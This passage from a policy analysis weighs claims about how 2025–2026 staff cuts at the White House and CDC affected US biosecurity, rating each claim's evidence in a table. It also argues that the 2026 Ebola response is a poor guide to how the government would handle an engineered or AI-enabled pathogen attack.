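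The critics are also fewer than they seem, because the same people are quoted repeatedly. Friedrichs led the CSIS report and is quoted in the *Post* investigation and two of the NOTUS articles. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned from CDC in protest, appears in much of the coverage of that agency. Both know the system well but are defending work they used to lead. The people issuing the administration's denials have just as much at stake.

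| Claim | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The White House lost most of its capacity to coordinate biosecurity from 2025 to mid-2026 | Well supported | Several former officials agree, and the White House did not dispute the numbers |
| CDC lost many outbreak specialists and most of its center directors | Well supported | Press and union counts point the same way |
| Lost White House staff delayed the two research policies | Plausible | The timing fits, but policy disputes could also explain it |
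| Aid cuts delayed detection of Ebola in 2026 | Plausible | Groups on the ground lost staff, but poor tests and conflict also caused delay |
| Weak American coordination prolonged the Ebola outbreak | Plausible | Experts warned of it, but no review has measured the effect |
| CDC layoffs made the Ebola outbreak larger | Unproven | CDC responded faster than in 2014 or 2018 |
| Staff cuts caused the surge in measles | Unproven | The outbreak began first, and vaccination policy changed too |
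| The country would now handle an AI-enabled attack worse | Plausible but untested | It has fewer specialists, but no such attack is known to have happened |

The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak is a poor guide to how the government would handle an attack with an engineered pathogen. Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, and CDC has worked on it for decades. A new respiratory virus could reach many American cities before anyone knew what to test for. Officials would need state investigators, forecasters and White House coordinators, who were barely needed at home during the 2026 outbreak. Crystal Grant, a researcher at the Council on Strategic Risks, told the *Post* that the worst AI dangers are still some way off, which leaves time to prepare.
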